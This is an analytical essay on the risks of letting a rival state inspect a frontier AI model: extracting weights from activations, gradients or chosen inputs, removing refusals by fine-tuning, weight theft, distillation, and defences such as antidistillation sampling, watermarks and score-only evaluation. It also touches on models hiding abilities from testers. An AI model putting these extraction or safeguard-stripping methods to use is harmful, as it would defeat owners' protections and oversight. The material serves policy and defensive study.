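If B sees both *x* and *y*, each token gives it linear equations in the unknown weights. When *M* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, 10,000 independent pairs determine its 100 million weights. A rollout in which the model writes 10,000 tokens could supply nearly all of these pairs, and solving the equations takes about 10¹² operations, which a modern processor can do in seconds. In the last layer, B can recover *W* only up to an unknown matrix *G* from logits alone, but it can solve for *W* itself if it also sees the vectors *h*.

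The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much access B would need. If the model has 100 layers and B receives one 10,000-number vector per layer at 16 bits per number, B gets up to 16 million bits per token. The vectors for half a million tokens, which B could collect in about 50 rollouts, would then contain as many bits as a trillion weights. B would need more in practice, because vectors from ordinary text may vary little in some directions and rounding adds errors. If the model is a mixture of experts, B would also need text that activates every expert.

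Whether B can solve for the weights directly depends on which activations A reveals. If A reveals only a block's inputs and outputs, the smooth function inside the block still hides the individual steps. B would then have to train a small network to reproduce the block, which should be far easier than training a whole model because B knows both the input and the correct output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks this kind of block more directly. The block multiplies a smooth function of one weighted sum by another weighted sum, and the attack adds the block's outputs for an input *x* and its opposite −*x*. A common smooth function is SiLU(*t*) = *t*/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), for which SiLU(*t*) − SiLU(−*t*) = *t*. The addition therefore cancels the smooth function and leaves only products of weighted sums, which are easier to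 analyse.

That attack requires B to choose the vector that goes into the block. Evaluators sometimes want to do this, for example to see whether changing an activation stops the model from refusing, but A can let them read activations without letting them set any.

The same distinction applies to attention. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover all the weights of a simple attention layer by feeding it chosen vectors. When the input is a single vector, that vector gets all the attention, and the attacker can read one set of weights directly from the output. When the input is two vectors, the layer mixes them in proportions that the attacker can work out from the output, and each query then gives a linear equation in the remaining weights. The method takes about *d*² queries, or 100 million if *d* is 10,000,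 and far fewer if the layer's table of weights has a simpler structure, as it often does.

Real transformers run many attention calculations, called heads, side by side. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that with multiple heads, different weights can produce identical outputs, so no number of queries can always identify the original weights. This gives A little protection, because an equivalent set of weights would work just as well for B. The researchers prove their results mathematically for single layers and don't test the method on a trained language model.

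B could also use activations without solving for A's weights, by training its own model to match them. Owners have long done this to compress their own models, because it gives the smaller model a target at many layers instead of only at the output. Activations in A's model don't correspond directly to those in B's, so B would also have to train a mapping between them.

### Gradients and fine-tuning

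A gradient lists how much an output would change if each number it depends on changed slightly. An evaluator may want gradients with respect to the input to search efficiently for a prompt that makes the model give a forbidden answer. Gradients also greatly reduce the work of an extraction attack. In the example with one neuron, the gradient at any point where the neuron is on would be (6, 12), so a single gradient gives B the ratio of the weights without any search for the bend. Abad and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Smitha Milli and colleagues rebuilt network parameters from gradients that a service supplied as explanations of its predictions.

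Gradients with respect to the weights reveal more. For the step *y* = *M x*, the gradient for one token is a table in which every row is a multiple of *x*, so B can recover the activation except for its scale. An owner that withholds activations but returns weight gradients therefore reveals much of what it meant to hide.

Fine-tuning on A's machines gives B no weights and, if A runs the training itself, no gradients. B sends examples and can then query the adapted model. B can't train the model to output its own weights, because the model computes with them but never receives them as text. B gains mainly from the answers, because it can train the model to stop refusing and to present solutions in a form suited to B's student model, such as a full explanation of each step.

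Fine-tuning services can also leak log-probabilities by accident. The training error on a one-token answer is that token's negative log-probability. If A reports the error for each example before training has changed the weights much, B can find the log-probability of any token, even though A has switched log-probabilities off. Repeating this across the vocabulary would make the attack on the last layer possible again. A can prevent this by reporting one average error for a large batch, as long as B can't vary the examples in the batch one at a time.

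Nobody appears to have rebuilt a complete large language model from activations or gradients, or to have measured how much fine-tuning access improves a rival's copy. Researchers could test both on an open model, without A's cooperation. For the first, one team could record the model's activations during a few hundred rollouts, and another team without the weights could try to reconstruct it. Until someone does this, A has to judge the risk of sharing activations from small experiments and arithmetic, both of which suggest that a modest number of rollouts could reveal a great deal.

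## Handing over the weights

If A gives B the weights and the code to run them, B has the model, whereas with only activations B would still have to solve equations or train new networks to get anything like it. B can also keep querying the model for years, so its gain doesn't depend on which questions it thought to ask during the inspection.

### What the holder can do

An owner that runs a model on its own machines can limit the number of queries, record them, and close misused accounts. It loses these controls when it hands over the weights. B can then run the model as often as its computing power allows, and A will not see the questions or the answers.

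Most safeguards stay behind as well. The filters that catch dangerous requests are usually separate programs on the owner's servers, and B has no reason to install them. The model's own refusals are in the weights, but they were added by fine-tuning and can be removed by more of it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a 2023 paper in which Simon Lermen and colleagues efficiently removed refusals this way from a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The study also describes WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a published model with 6 billion weights, on data about malicious software.

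Once B holds the weights, the limits on distillation disappear too, including any cap on queries. B can produce any amount of text and see every logit and activation behind it. It can use the model as a judge through months of reinforcement learning, or train a smaller version that is cheaper to run.

B can also copy the file for its companies, armed forces or allies, and A has no say in how many copies exist. Each new holder makes a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each holder had a 5% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the risk of a leak would be 5% with one holder and 23% with five (1 − 0.95⁵).

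A cannot reverse any of this. Even if A watches B delete the weights, A cannot tell whether B kept another copy, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original. A copy loses value as newer models appear, and quickly for a rival only a few months behind. But a state or group with no AI developers would keep an ability it could not have built itself.

### Training costs and running costs

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who holds the weights needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more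 than 15 trillion tokens.

Those figures are two years old, but newer ones support the same conclusion. The table combines them with results from earlier sections. It assumes B rents processors at $3 an hour.

| What B pays for | Approximate cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training a Chinese model twice at full scale | Hundreds of millions of dollars | CNAS, 2026 |
| Running one evaluation of 280 million tokens | $1,400 | RAND's upper estimate of running costs, 2024 |
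| The same evaluation, bought from the providers | $4,400 | Average per model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 2025 |
| Writing 800,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each | $40,000 | RAND's upper estimate, 2024 |
| Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 examples | $20 | Seven processor-hours in the s1 experiment, 2025 |
| The same fine-tuning for a model with a trillion weights | $650 | The s1 figure, if the cost grows in proportion to the weights |

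The last row is the least certain, because a very large model needs many processors working together and B's engineers would have to set that up. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. B saves the most if it lacked the chips or expertise to train the model itself. A rival that already has a model nearly as good saves much less, since it would have spent most of the money anyway.

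### What the weights leave out

B would not get the data A trained on, the code that ran the training, or the record of failed experiments, so it could run A's current model and still be unable to train the next one. Hurel and colleagues had experts rate how much each kind of access helps an outsider. The experts rated access to a model's internals as high risk for outright theft of the model, but only medium risk for learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar one. They rated access to the training data as high risk for that second purpose. The ratings come from workshops about private evaluators, and the study calls them indicative, but the difference between stealing a model and learning to build one matters for states too.

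*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes that knowledge as spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. Some of it would fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. This makes it harder to protect than a file of weights, and also harder to collect in a single theft. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing information about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. Stolen weights would not have contained that information.

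The weights do reveal some of A's design. Anyone who has them can count the layers, measure the hidden dimension and see how the parts connect. Models also memorise fragments of their training text. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and others recovered such fragments from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Someone holding the weights can search for fragments without a query limit, but they would find only a small part of a training set of trillions of tokens.

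The weights also don't include the tools around the model. A's agents may succeed partly because of the scaffold that gives them access to a command line, controls what they remember and restarts them when they get stuck. B would have to write its own scaffold. Its engineers can do that, but at first they might get less out of the model than A does.

B also needs chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so one server could just hold the model. That would be enough for a research team or a small hacking unit, but B would need many thousands of processors to serve millions of people. Export controls can limit how widely B uses the model, but they would do little to stop B from using it for a few important tasks.

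### How well owners guard their weights

How much A gives up by handing over its weights depends partly on whether B could steal them anyway. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribing staff, getting a trained agent hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment or picking up electromagnetic signals from a computer. Another is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly let the attacker in, often for money. RAND treats this as a form of espionage, but a treaty that required A to hand over its weights would also give B a copy.

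RAND then defined five security levels (SL), each of which should stop a stronger kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | Access logs; a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of every copy |
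| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

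RAND judged that SL5 could not be reached at the time and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the first two levels but disagreed widely about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Leading developers were at about SL3 in 2026, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but this is the article's own judgement, and outsiders have no audit to check it against. RAND's 2026 study says only that most frontier developers might already follow practices close to those of the lower levels. Twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have written weight security into their safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety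 Policies*, but these commitments don't show how well the companies' defences would work.

If the SL3 estimate is about right, a state with a strong intelligence service might be able to steal the weights of a leading model without any inspection. The extra loss from handing them over would then be smaller than it first appears, but not zero, because a theft can fail or be discovered, and the thief may get an incomplete or outdated file.

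### Known leaks

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Soon afterwards, the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and weak protection. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked.

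LLaMA is the closest precedent for an inspection, because its owner chose who received the weights and they leaked anyway. No hostile government was involved. A rival state would presumably guard A's weights more carefully than a group of researchers did, if only to keep the advantage to itself, but it would also have far more reason to use them.

No theft of a leading model's weights by a foreign state appears to be publicly confirmed. When Hurel and colleagues gave a real example of model theft in May 2026, they cited OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which involved no stolen weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor. That would have let the group use the model, which is different from copying its weights. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak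 evidence that none has happened, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### A sealed machine in the owner's country

A and B could agree on a compromise. A would load the weights onto a machine with no outside connection, in a guarded building on its own territory, and B's experts would go there to run whatever tests they like, including fine-tuning and studying activations. They would leave with only their notes and results. B would get white-box access, and A would keep control of the weights as long as they didn't leak.

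RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and this arrangement would let a rival's specialists in. An inspection machine is easier to protect than a commercial service in one respect, because it has no customers and can stay offline. A company that sells a model has to keep it connected to the internet, and RAND doubted that anyone could defend a connected system against a determined and capable state with standard methods. The inspection machine's main weakness is that the likely thief would be in the same room. State hackers have spent years finding ways into computers that are not on any network, and reportedly got the Stuxnet sabotage program into an Iranian nuclear plant by having a mechanic plug in a USB device. A would have to search the visitors, supervise them and keep their electronics out.

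The weights are easier for A to protect because the file is so large. If the only link out of the machine carries one kilobyte a second, about 250 tokens, a terabyte of weights would take 32 years to pass through it. RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits like this. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not disturb legitimate work, and others said they don't work and get in everyone's way. Such limits suit an inspection better than a commercial service, because B needs to take out only a small amount of data.

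However, a bandwidth limit that stops the weights does not stop a distillation dataset. The LIMO training set had at most 13.4 million tokens, or about 54 megabytes of text, which would pass through the same link in 15 hours. A would need people to read what leaves the room, as well as a slow connection.

B also has reasons to distrust the machine, because A built it and could have loaded a weaker model or hidden something in it that records B's tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust, but note that it may still be hard to confirm that the right model is running there. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure still need research and construction. For now, a sealed machine would depend mostly on guards, searches and agreed procedures.

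### A copy on neutral ground

Moving the machine to a third country might reassure B that A can't interfere with it, but a government that answers to neither side would then have physical control of A's weights. RAND warns that weights are much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. At the extreme, a government can take a building by force. During Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country.

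The host would also come under pressure from both A and B, and could sell or trade any weights it copied. A would have to guard against copying by the host as well as by B, and B would still have to check that A had delivered the right model. Neutral ground therefore makes sense mainly if both sides keep guards at the machine and can destroy the storage immediately. Otherwise, A would do better to keep the machine at home.

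### Encrypted weights

A could in principle give B an encrypted copy of the weights and keep the key, but B could not test the model with that copy alone. Some processor has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so their security depends on who controls that processor.

Newer AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which keeps decrypted data inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. RAND's experts strongly favoured it as the next step in protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use. Protecting the weights this way would be much harder if B kept the machine. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. According to RAND, an attacker can freeze memory chips with liquid nitrogen to preserve the keys in them, drill into a security chip, or fire a laser at a transistor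 to make it malfunction. B could work on the machine for years and would only have to succeed once to get an unencrypted copy of the model.

Scher and Thiergart also describe an option they call speculative, in which one part of the model, perhaps a single layer, stays in a monitored data centre while the rest runs elsewhere, so that nobody can use the model without going through the monitor. They add that this part would have to be very hard to reproduce. The last layer would be a poor choice because B would hold everything before it and would know the vector *h*, which is enough to solve for *W*. A middle layer would be harder to recover, but B could choose the vectors it sent there, and Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that all the weights of a simple attention layer can be recovered under that condition.

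Encryption works better as an extra safeguard on a machine in A's own country, or on protected hardware that runs agreed tests and releases only a score.

### An older or smaller model

A could offer the weights of last year's model instead of this year's. B would still keep that model permanently, but it would gain little capability if its own models were already better. The same is true of a small model that A trained for cheap everyday use.

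B could learn something about the new model indirectly, by studying the old one. B could test the old model with plain queries, then with fine-tuning and full access to its internals, and measure how much ability the plain queries had missed. Suppose the old model broke into 10% of the practice networks at first and 25% after fine-tuning. B could then allow for a similar gap when it had only black-box access to the new model. This correction would be rough, because the gap might be different in a new model, especially if A trained it in a new way.

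Before offering an old model, A should check whether the new model was built from the same base model. If it was, B would hold the starting weights of the model it wants to copy, which would make subliminal learning from A's harmless-looking answers possible. An old model with a different base does not create this problem.

### Weights the owner has already published

RAND excludes published models from its study because there is no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. For the same reason, proliferation is not an argument against inspecting these models. B can already download DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, run it on its own machines and fine-tune away its refusals.

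As a result, American government evaluators can examine many leading Chinese models in full, but Chinese evaluators can't do the same with Claude or GPT. According to Hurel and colleagues, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was told in 2025 to assess the security risks of adversaries' AI systems. Evaluators still can't learn everything from published weights. The owner may run a later version on its own servers, connect the model to tools that it hasn't released, or keep a stronger model unpublished. To evaluate any of these, B would need the owner's cooperation, just as it would with a closed model.

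### The evaluator's case for white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving evaluators more than a model's answers. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, evaluators with only black-box access can try a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge why an input led to an output, because they can't see what happened in between. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that rigorous audits may need white-box access, along with knowledge about how the developer built and trained the model.

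*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a partial counterargument. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that this access works for any kind of model, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and lets the auditor observe the system's actual behaviour. It leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access. The argument about actual behaviour is weaker between rivals, because the owner may have prepared the model for the test and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

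Regulators have moved towards more access without asking for the weights themselves. Companies that sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act commit to giving outside evaluators sufficient access, which can include internal components and versions without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues say nobody has settled what "sufficient access" means.

I think the evaluators are right that answers alone leave important gaps, but they can get most of what they need through access to the weights, without having a copy. They can fine-tune the model and study its activations just as well on a machine the owner controls, provided they can trust the machine. The table goes through the conclusions B might want to reach.

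| What B wants to conclude | What it needs | Does it need its own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Answers | No |
| It can do the task once its refusals are gone | A version without refusals, or fine-tuning on A's machines | No |
| It is hiding an ability | Fine-tuning, activations and many attempts | No, if B trusts the machine |
| Some prompt draws out a forbidden answer | Answers may be enough; gradients make the search faster | No |
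| The model under test is the one A uses | A comparison of the two on hardware B trusts | No, and a copy would not settle it |
| A has not seen B's test questions | A machine that A can't monitor | Only if no such machine exists |
| A test invented next year would give the same result | The same weights, kept unchanged | No, a sealed copy would do |
| No method could ever draw out the ability | More than anyone can offer today | No, and a copy would not settle it |

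The best reason for B to hold the weights is that it may not want A to see its questions about weapons or network attacks, and its own building is the safest place to ask them. But even a complete copy doesn't prove that A uses the same model elsewhere, and it doesn't include the knowledge of A's training that Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to have. B would still have to trust A on both points.

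## Measures that let a rival test a model but not train on it

Even if the weights stay on a guarded machine, a rival state that tests the model can train on the text it takes away. The host state can look for signs of distillation, alter the answers, mark them, let only scores leave the machine, or make the rival promise not to train on anything it obtains. A measure is worthwhile if it reduces the text's value for training by more than it reduces the rival's evidence about the model. Companies developed most of these measures to catch a few dishonest customers among millions, and some make little sense when the only customer is a government that the host has invited.

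### Looking for signs of distillation

A provider can't see what customers do with a model's answers, so it looks for patterns in how they use the model. In the September advisory, American security agencies tell companies to watch for use that continues day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic also found near-identical prompts on one narrow skill. An honest test of a model's hacking ability would produce much the same patterns.

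| Warning sign | Alleged distillation campaigns | B's honest test |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek | 750,000 exchanges, for 15,000 rollouts of 50 calls each |
| Repetition | Near-identical prompts, tens of thousands of times | 300 attempts at each of fifty practice networks |
| Narrow focus on a valuable skill | Coding, reasoning, use of tools | Breaking into networks |
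| Constant use | Requests day and night | Test software that runs day and night |
| Interest in reasoning | Requests for step-by-step explanations | Requests for traces, to see whether the model held back |

If a classifier flags 95% of distillers and 95% of inspectors, a flag doesn't help A tell which of the two B is. Single requests are also hard to judge. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a researcher and a distiller may both ask for the steps of a proof. They expect methods that examine many related requests together to work better, but they infer from public reports that providers have so far caught campaigns this way mainly after the fact.

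B may also run an honest test in March and decide in May to train on the logs. No classifier could have detected that decision from the March traffic.

Monitoring is more useful for checking that B keeps to an agreed plan. A knows who B is and how many rollouts it is entitled to, so A can look for requests that no test needs, such as grading another model's attempts or writing thousands of new programming tasks. B loses no evidence when these requests are blocked, and blocking them prevents two of the uses of a teacher model that need the least text. It does not stop B from training on the rollouts it is entitled to.

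Having the model refuse a whole subject is more effective. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity requests, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that these stopped a rival developer from using it to improve its own model's hacking. But the same safeguards would also prevent an inspector from measuring the model's hacking ability.

### Answers that make poor training data

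Another approach is to let B ask what it likes but change the answers so that a student learns little from them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the teacher is choosing its tokens. The owner doesn't know what student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It calculates once how the proxy's weights would have to shift for the proxy to get worse at some task, such as school mathematics, and makes a second copy with its weights shifted slightly that way. Before the teacher writes each token, the program asks both copies how likely they find every candidate:

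Δ(token) = (log-probability in the worsened copy − log-probability in the original proxy) / ε

Here ε is the size of the shift. If the worsened copy favours a token more than the original does, then training on that token pushes the proxy towards being worse. The program adds this quantity to the teacher's own preference and samples from

probability ∝ exp(log *p*(token) / *T* + λ Δ(token))

where *p* is the teacher's probability, *T* the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the poisoning.

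The three-token teacher from earlier has logits of 5, 3 and 1 at *T* = 1. If the first token would help a student and the second would harm it, so that λΔ is −1 for the first, +1 for the second and 0 for the third, the scores become 4, 4 and 1. The probabilities then change from 87%, 12% and 1.6% to 49%, 49% and 2.4%. The teacher still rarely produces its lowest-scoring token, but it produces the second token about four times as often as before.

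Savani and colleagues used a version of R1 with 7 billion weights as the teacher and a Llama model, whose family differed from the proxy's, as the student. They could make distillation lower the student's score while the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's output more random, did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

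That is a much better trade-off than random noise offers, but it makes the text worse. In one sample from a setting where the teacher's accuracy was about 71%, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", apologised that it was not designed to help with sales calculations, and then solved the problem correctly. An inspector checking this trace for signs of a withheld ability would have good reason to be suspicious. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge such a defence, because the traces also have to stay fluent and usable.

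### Rewriting and disguise

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher unchanged and have a second model rewrite each trace the teacher produces. They used an automated search to find the rewriting instruction that most reduced the accuracy of a set of stand-in students. Training on the rewritten traces lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the originals, and stronger students lost more. Paraphrasing the traces again, or giving more weight to their most informative steps, lowered accuracy further.

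The teacher model's measured accuracy rose by about 3% on one set of mathematics problems and 22% on a harder one, because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. That would suit a company, but it would mislead B, which would credit A's model with the rewriter's abilities as well as its own. The rewriter has less room to help in a network intrusion, because the commands have already run by the time it sees them.

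Other researchers have tried to make the changes hard to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that alters only a few influential parts of a trace and keeps the rest coherent. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, change the teacher's style. They record its activations while it answers normally and while it answers in an unhelpful style, average the difference, and add that difference to its activations when it answers suspected distillers. Its answers might then digress into an irrelevant problem, use a lot of jargon, or follow a wrong line of reasoning before returning to the right one. The system picks a style for each request, so the same prompt can produce different styles. In their experiments, student models learned less, while most of the teacher's answers stayed correct.

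Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that the owner already has a working detector to decide whom to treat this way. That assumption is reasonable in research, but the detector doesn't work in an inspection. Their method also inserts false starts into the reasoning, and false starts are one sign evaluators use to decide whether a model is struggling or pretending to.

### How much protection survives a capable rival

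Most of these experiments tested a student that trained on everything it received and then stopped. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested a student that estimated how much each trace would improve it and gave the useful ones more weight. This raised its accuracy by roughly half against the best defences they tested (from 20% to 30%, say). They call this a lower bound because the student sent no new queries. They also report that trace rewriting of the kind Ma and colleagues use can substantially reduce trace quality, although Ma and colleagues say their method preserves meaning and coherence.

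Allouah and colleagues propose a defence that needs less computation. It steers the teacher away from text to which it assigns a much higher probability than a weak model standing in for the student does. This makes sense for a company, since a student learns most from text that only the strong model would write. It is a problem in an inspection, because that text is also the best evidence that A's model can do something weaker models can't.

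Javaheri and colleagues let the student continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, as a serious developer would. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The two milder settings hurt the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it did almost as well as a student distilled from clean data, and better than one that had skipped distillation. They attribute this to distillation widening the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, which reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve more often. By then, bad habits from the poisoned text matter much less. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but only because it had made the teacher so bad.

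The same researchers found that reinforcement learning also closed most of the gap between training on full traces and training on traces rebuilt from summaries, which weakens the case for summaries too. These results all come from mathematics, with student models of at most 3 billion weights. A state's developers work with far larger models and have more computing power to repair a poisoned one, so there is little reason to expect the defence to do better against them. At the milder settings, the defence would reduce the performance B came to measure by 10 to 30% while taking almost nothing from B's student.

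### Degraded answers and false results

The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". According to Help Net Security, the suggested methods include limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style, and sending suspected operators to a less capable model without telling them. The agencies also mention adding controlled noise to the outputs, which makes extraction harder but also makes the outputs somewhat less accurate.

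Suppose A and B agree that a model may succeed in at most 10% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of network, and A's model succeeds in 12%. If a defence against distillation lowers that success rate by 30%, B measures about 8.4% and wrongly concludes that the model is within the limit. Small drops in accuracy per step have a larger effect on long tasks. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time completes the task about 61% of the time. If altered sampling lowers its accuracy to 97% per step, it does so about 22% of the time.

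The agencies partly address this by saying that AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators should be told about changes to a model. That works between an American company and an American evaluator who trust each other. But a Chinese inspector testing an American model would belong to the group the advisory describes as the likely distillers, and would have to trust the American side to disclose the changes honestly.

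If B discovered that the inspected model did worse than the one A uses elsewhere, a dishonest A could say that its protection against distillation had switched on by mistake. This would be plausible, and B could not easily refute it without access to the detector, which A would want to keep secret. An inspecting state that disliked a reassuring result could also claim that A must have degraded the answers, and use the claim to demand the weights.

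A and B could remove the excuse by agreeing that A switches off every such measure during a test, and that a test with altered answers is void whatever the reason. B could then repeat the void test at A's expense. The signature in the model's logits or token rankings would help B notice a swapped model, but it would not reveal a change that only affects which token the program picks.

A would do better to alter the copy of the transcripts that B takes home. The model could run the tests unaltered, and B's experts could read the original transcripts on A's premises. A would then openly rewrite the transcripts before B took them away. B's score would be valid, and the text would probably be less useful for training, at least to a rival that didn't put much effort into repairing it.

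### Marks that show up in the student

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that a student model picks up in training. It doesn't prevent distillation, but it lets the owner later test a suspect model for the pattern. The best-known kind favours certain tokens. If a secret key selects half the vocabulary and the teacher model picks those tokens more often, a text of 200 tokens might contain 130 of them instead of the expected 100. Chance would produce a surplus that large in only about one in 100,000 texts.

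Ma and colleagues trained three small models on marked traces to see which marks pass into a student. They asked each model 20 test questions and repeated the test 100 times. A false alarm means finding the mark in a student that never trained on marked text. Without any mark, the teacher scored 88.76% on the same school mathematics problems.

| Mark | Teacher's accuracy | Found in Llama-3.1-8B | Found in Llama-3.2-3B | Found in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Highest rate of false alarms |
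|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms swapped in | 88.76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Secret wave in the probabilities | 69.03% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Favoured tokens | 71.15% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 1% |
| Message inserted in the text | 88.76% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 2% |
| Rewritten traces (Ma and colleagues) | 90.98% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

The synonym mark is useless because it turns up everywhere. Favouring certain tokens lowered the teacher's score by more than 17 points, and the mark mostly disappeared in training. The last method writes a meaningless association, of the form "trigger = target", into a tenth of the traces. A student trained on these traces answers the trigger with the target, which other models don't do. The students described earlier that answered in French when given women's names had learned the same kind of rule.

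This mark also remained detectable after attempts to remove it by deleting the tokens around every equals sign, paraphrasing the traces, or using a training method designed to scrub watermarks. Each attempt made the student worse at mathematics. Ma and colleagues did not test the mark on students that later went through long reinforcement learning. Their method relies on the student imitating marked text, which B need not do if it uses A's model as a grader or trains on tasks A's model has written, so the method is unlikely to reveal either use.

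This kind of mark doesn't affect the inspection's measurements, because A can add it after scoring to the copies B takes home. But A should use a mark that appears only in inspection transcripts, because otherwise B could say that its model picked it up from text on the web or from ordinary paid access. A false-alarm rate of 2% is too high for an accusation between governments, since testing ten innocent models would produce at least one false alarm about 18% of the time. If A required two independent marks, the rate for each model would fall to 0.04%.

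B would also need protection against false accusations. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest claimant who can look inside a model may find a "mark" that happens to fit it. Its method therefore requires the owner to publish a timestamped commitment to the secret key beforehand. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the key but lets others check later that the owner hasn't changed it. A could deposit such a code before each inspection.

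Owners can put marks inside the model itself instead of in its answers, like a serial number. Giving each copy a different mark is called fingerprinting, and it could show which holder leaked a set of weights. In tests on a network with 215 million weights, all 20 marks survived fine-tuning and the removal of 90% of the weights, though the network had an unusual design in which neurons communicate in pulses. Riaño and colleagues say their method doesn't cover a new model trained only on the original's normal outputs, so these fingerprints don't help against distillation.

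### Letting only the scores out

These problems all arise because B receives the model's output text. A score-only evaluation keeps that text inside the machine. A and B first agree on the test software, and both check its code. A supplies its encrypted weights and B its encrypted test questions. In a step known as attestation, the processor then issues a signed statement identifying the software it has loaded. Each side releases its decryption key only if the statement matches the agreed software. The software runs the tests, erases both sides' inputs and reports only the scores.

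A table of scores carries very little. If B makes 300 attempts at each of fifty networks, each score is a number from 0 to 300, with 301 possible values. The whole table holds at most

50 × log₂(301) ≈ 412 bits

or about 52 bytes, less than this sentence. The 15,000 rollouts behind it would contain 150 million tokens of the model's writing, and up to 2.5 billion bits. To collect as much information as the LIMO training set could hold (13.4 million tokens at up to 17 bits each), B would need more than half a million inspections.

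The limit holds even if B cheats. B could write a test whose successes and failures encode information from the model's text, but 412 bits are enough for only about 24 tokens. If B sees the result of every attempt in order, it could receive 15,000 bits, or about 900 tokens, so A would prefer to release only totals. Error messages and running times would also have to stay inside the machine, because they can carry information too. An ordinary program should do the scoring, and it should score only A's model, since otherwise B could use the machine to grade its own student model.

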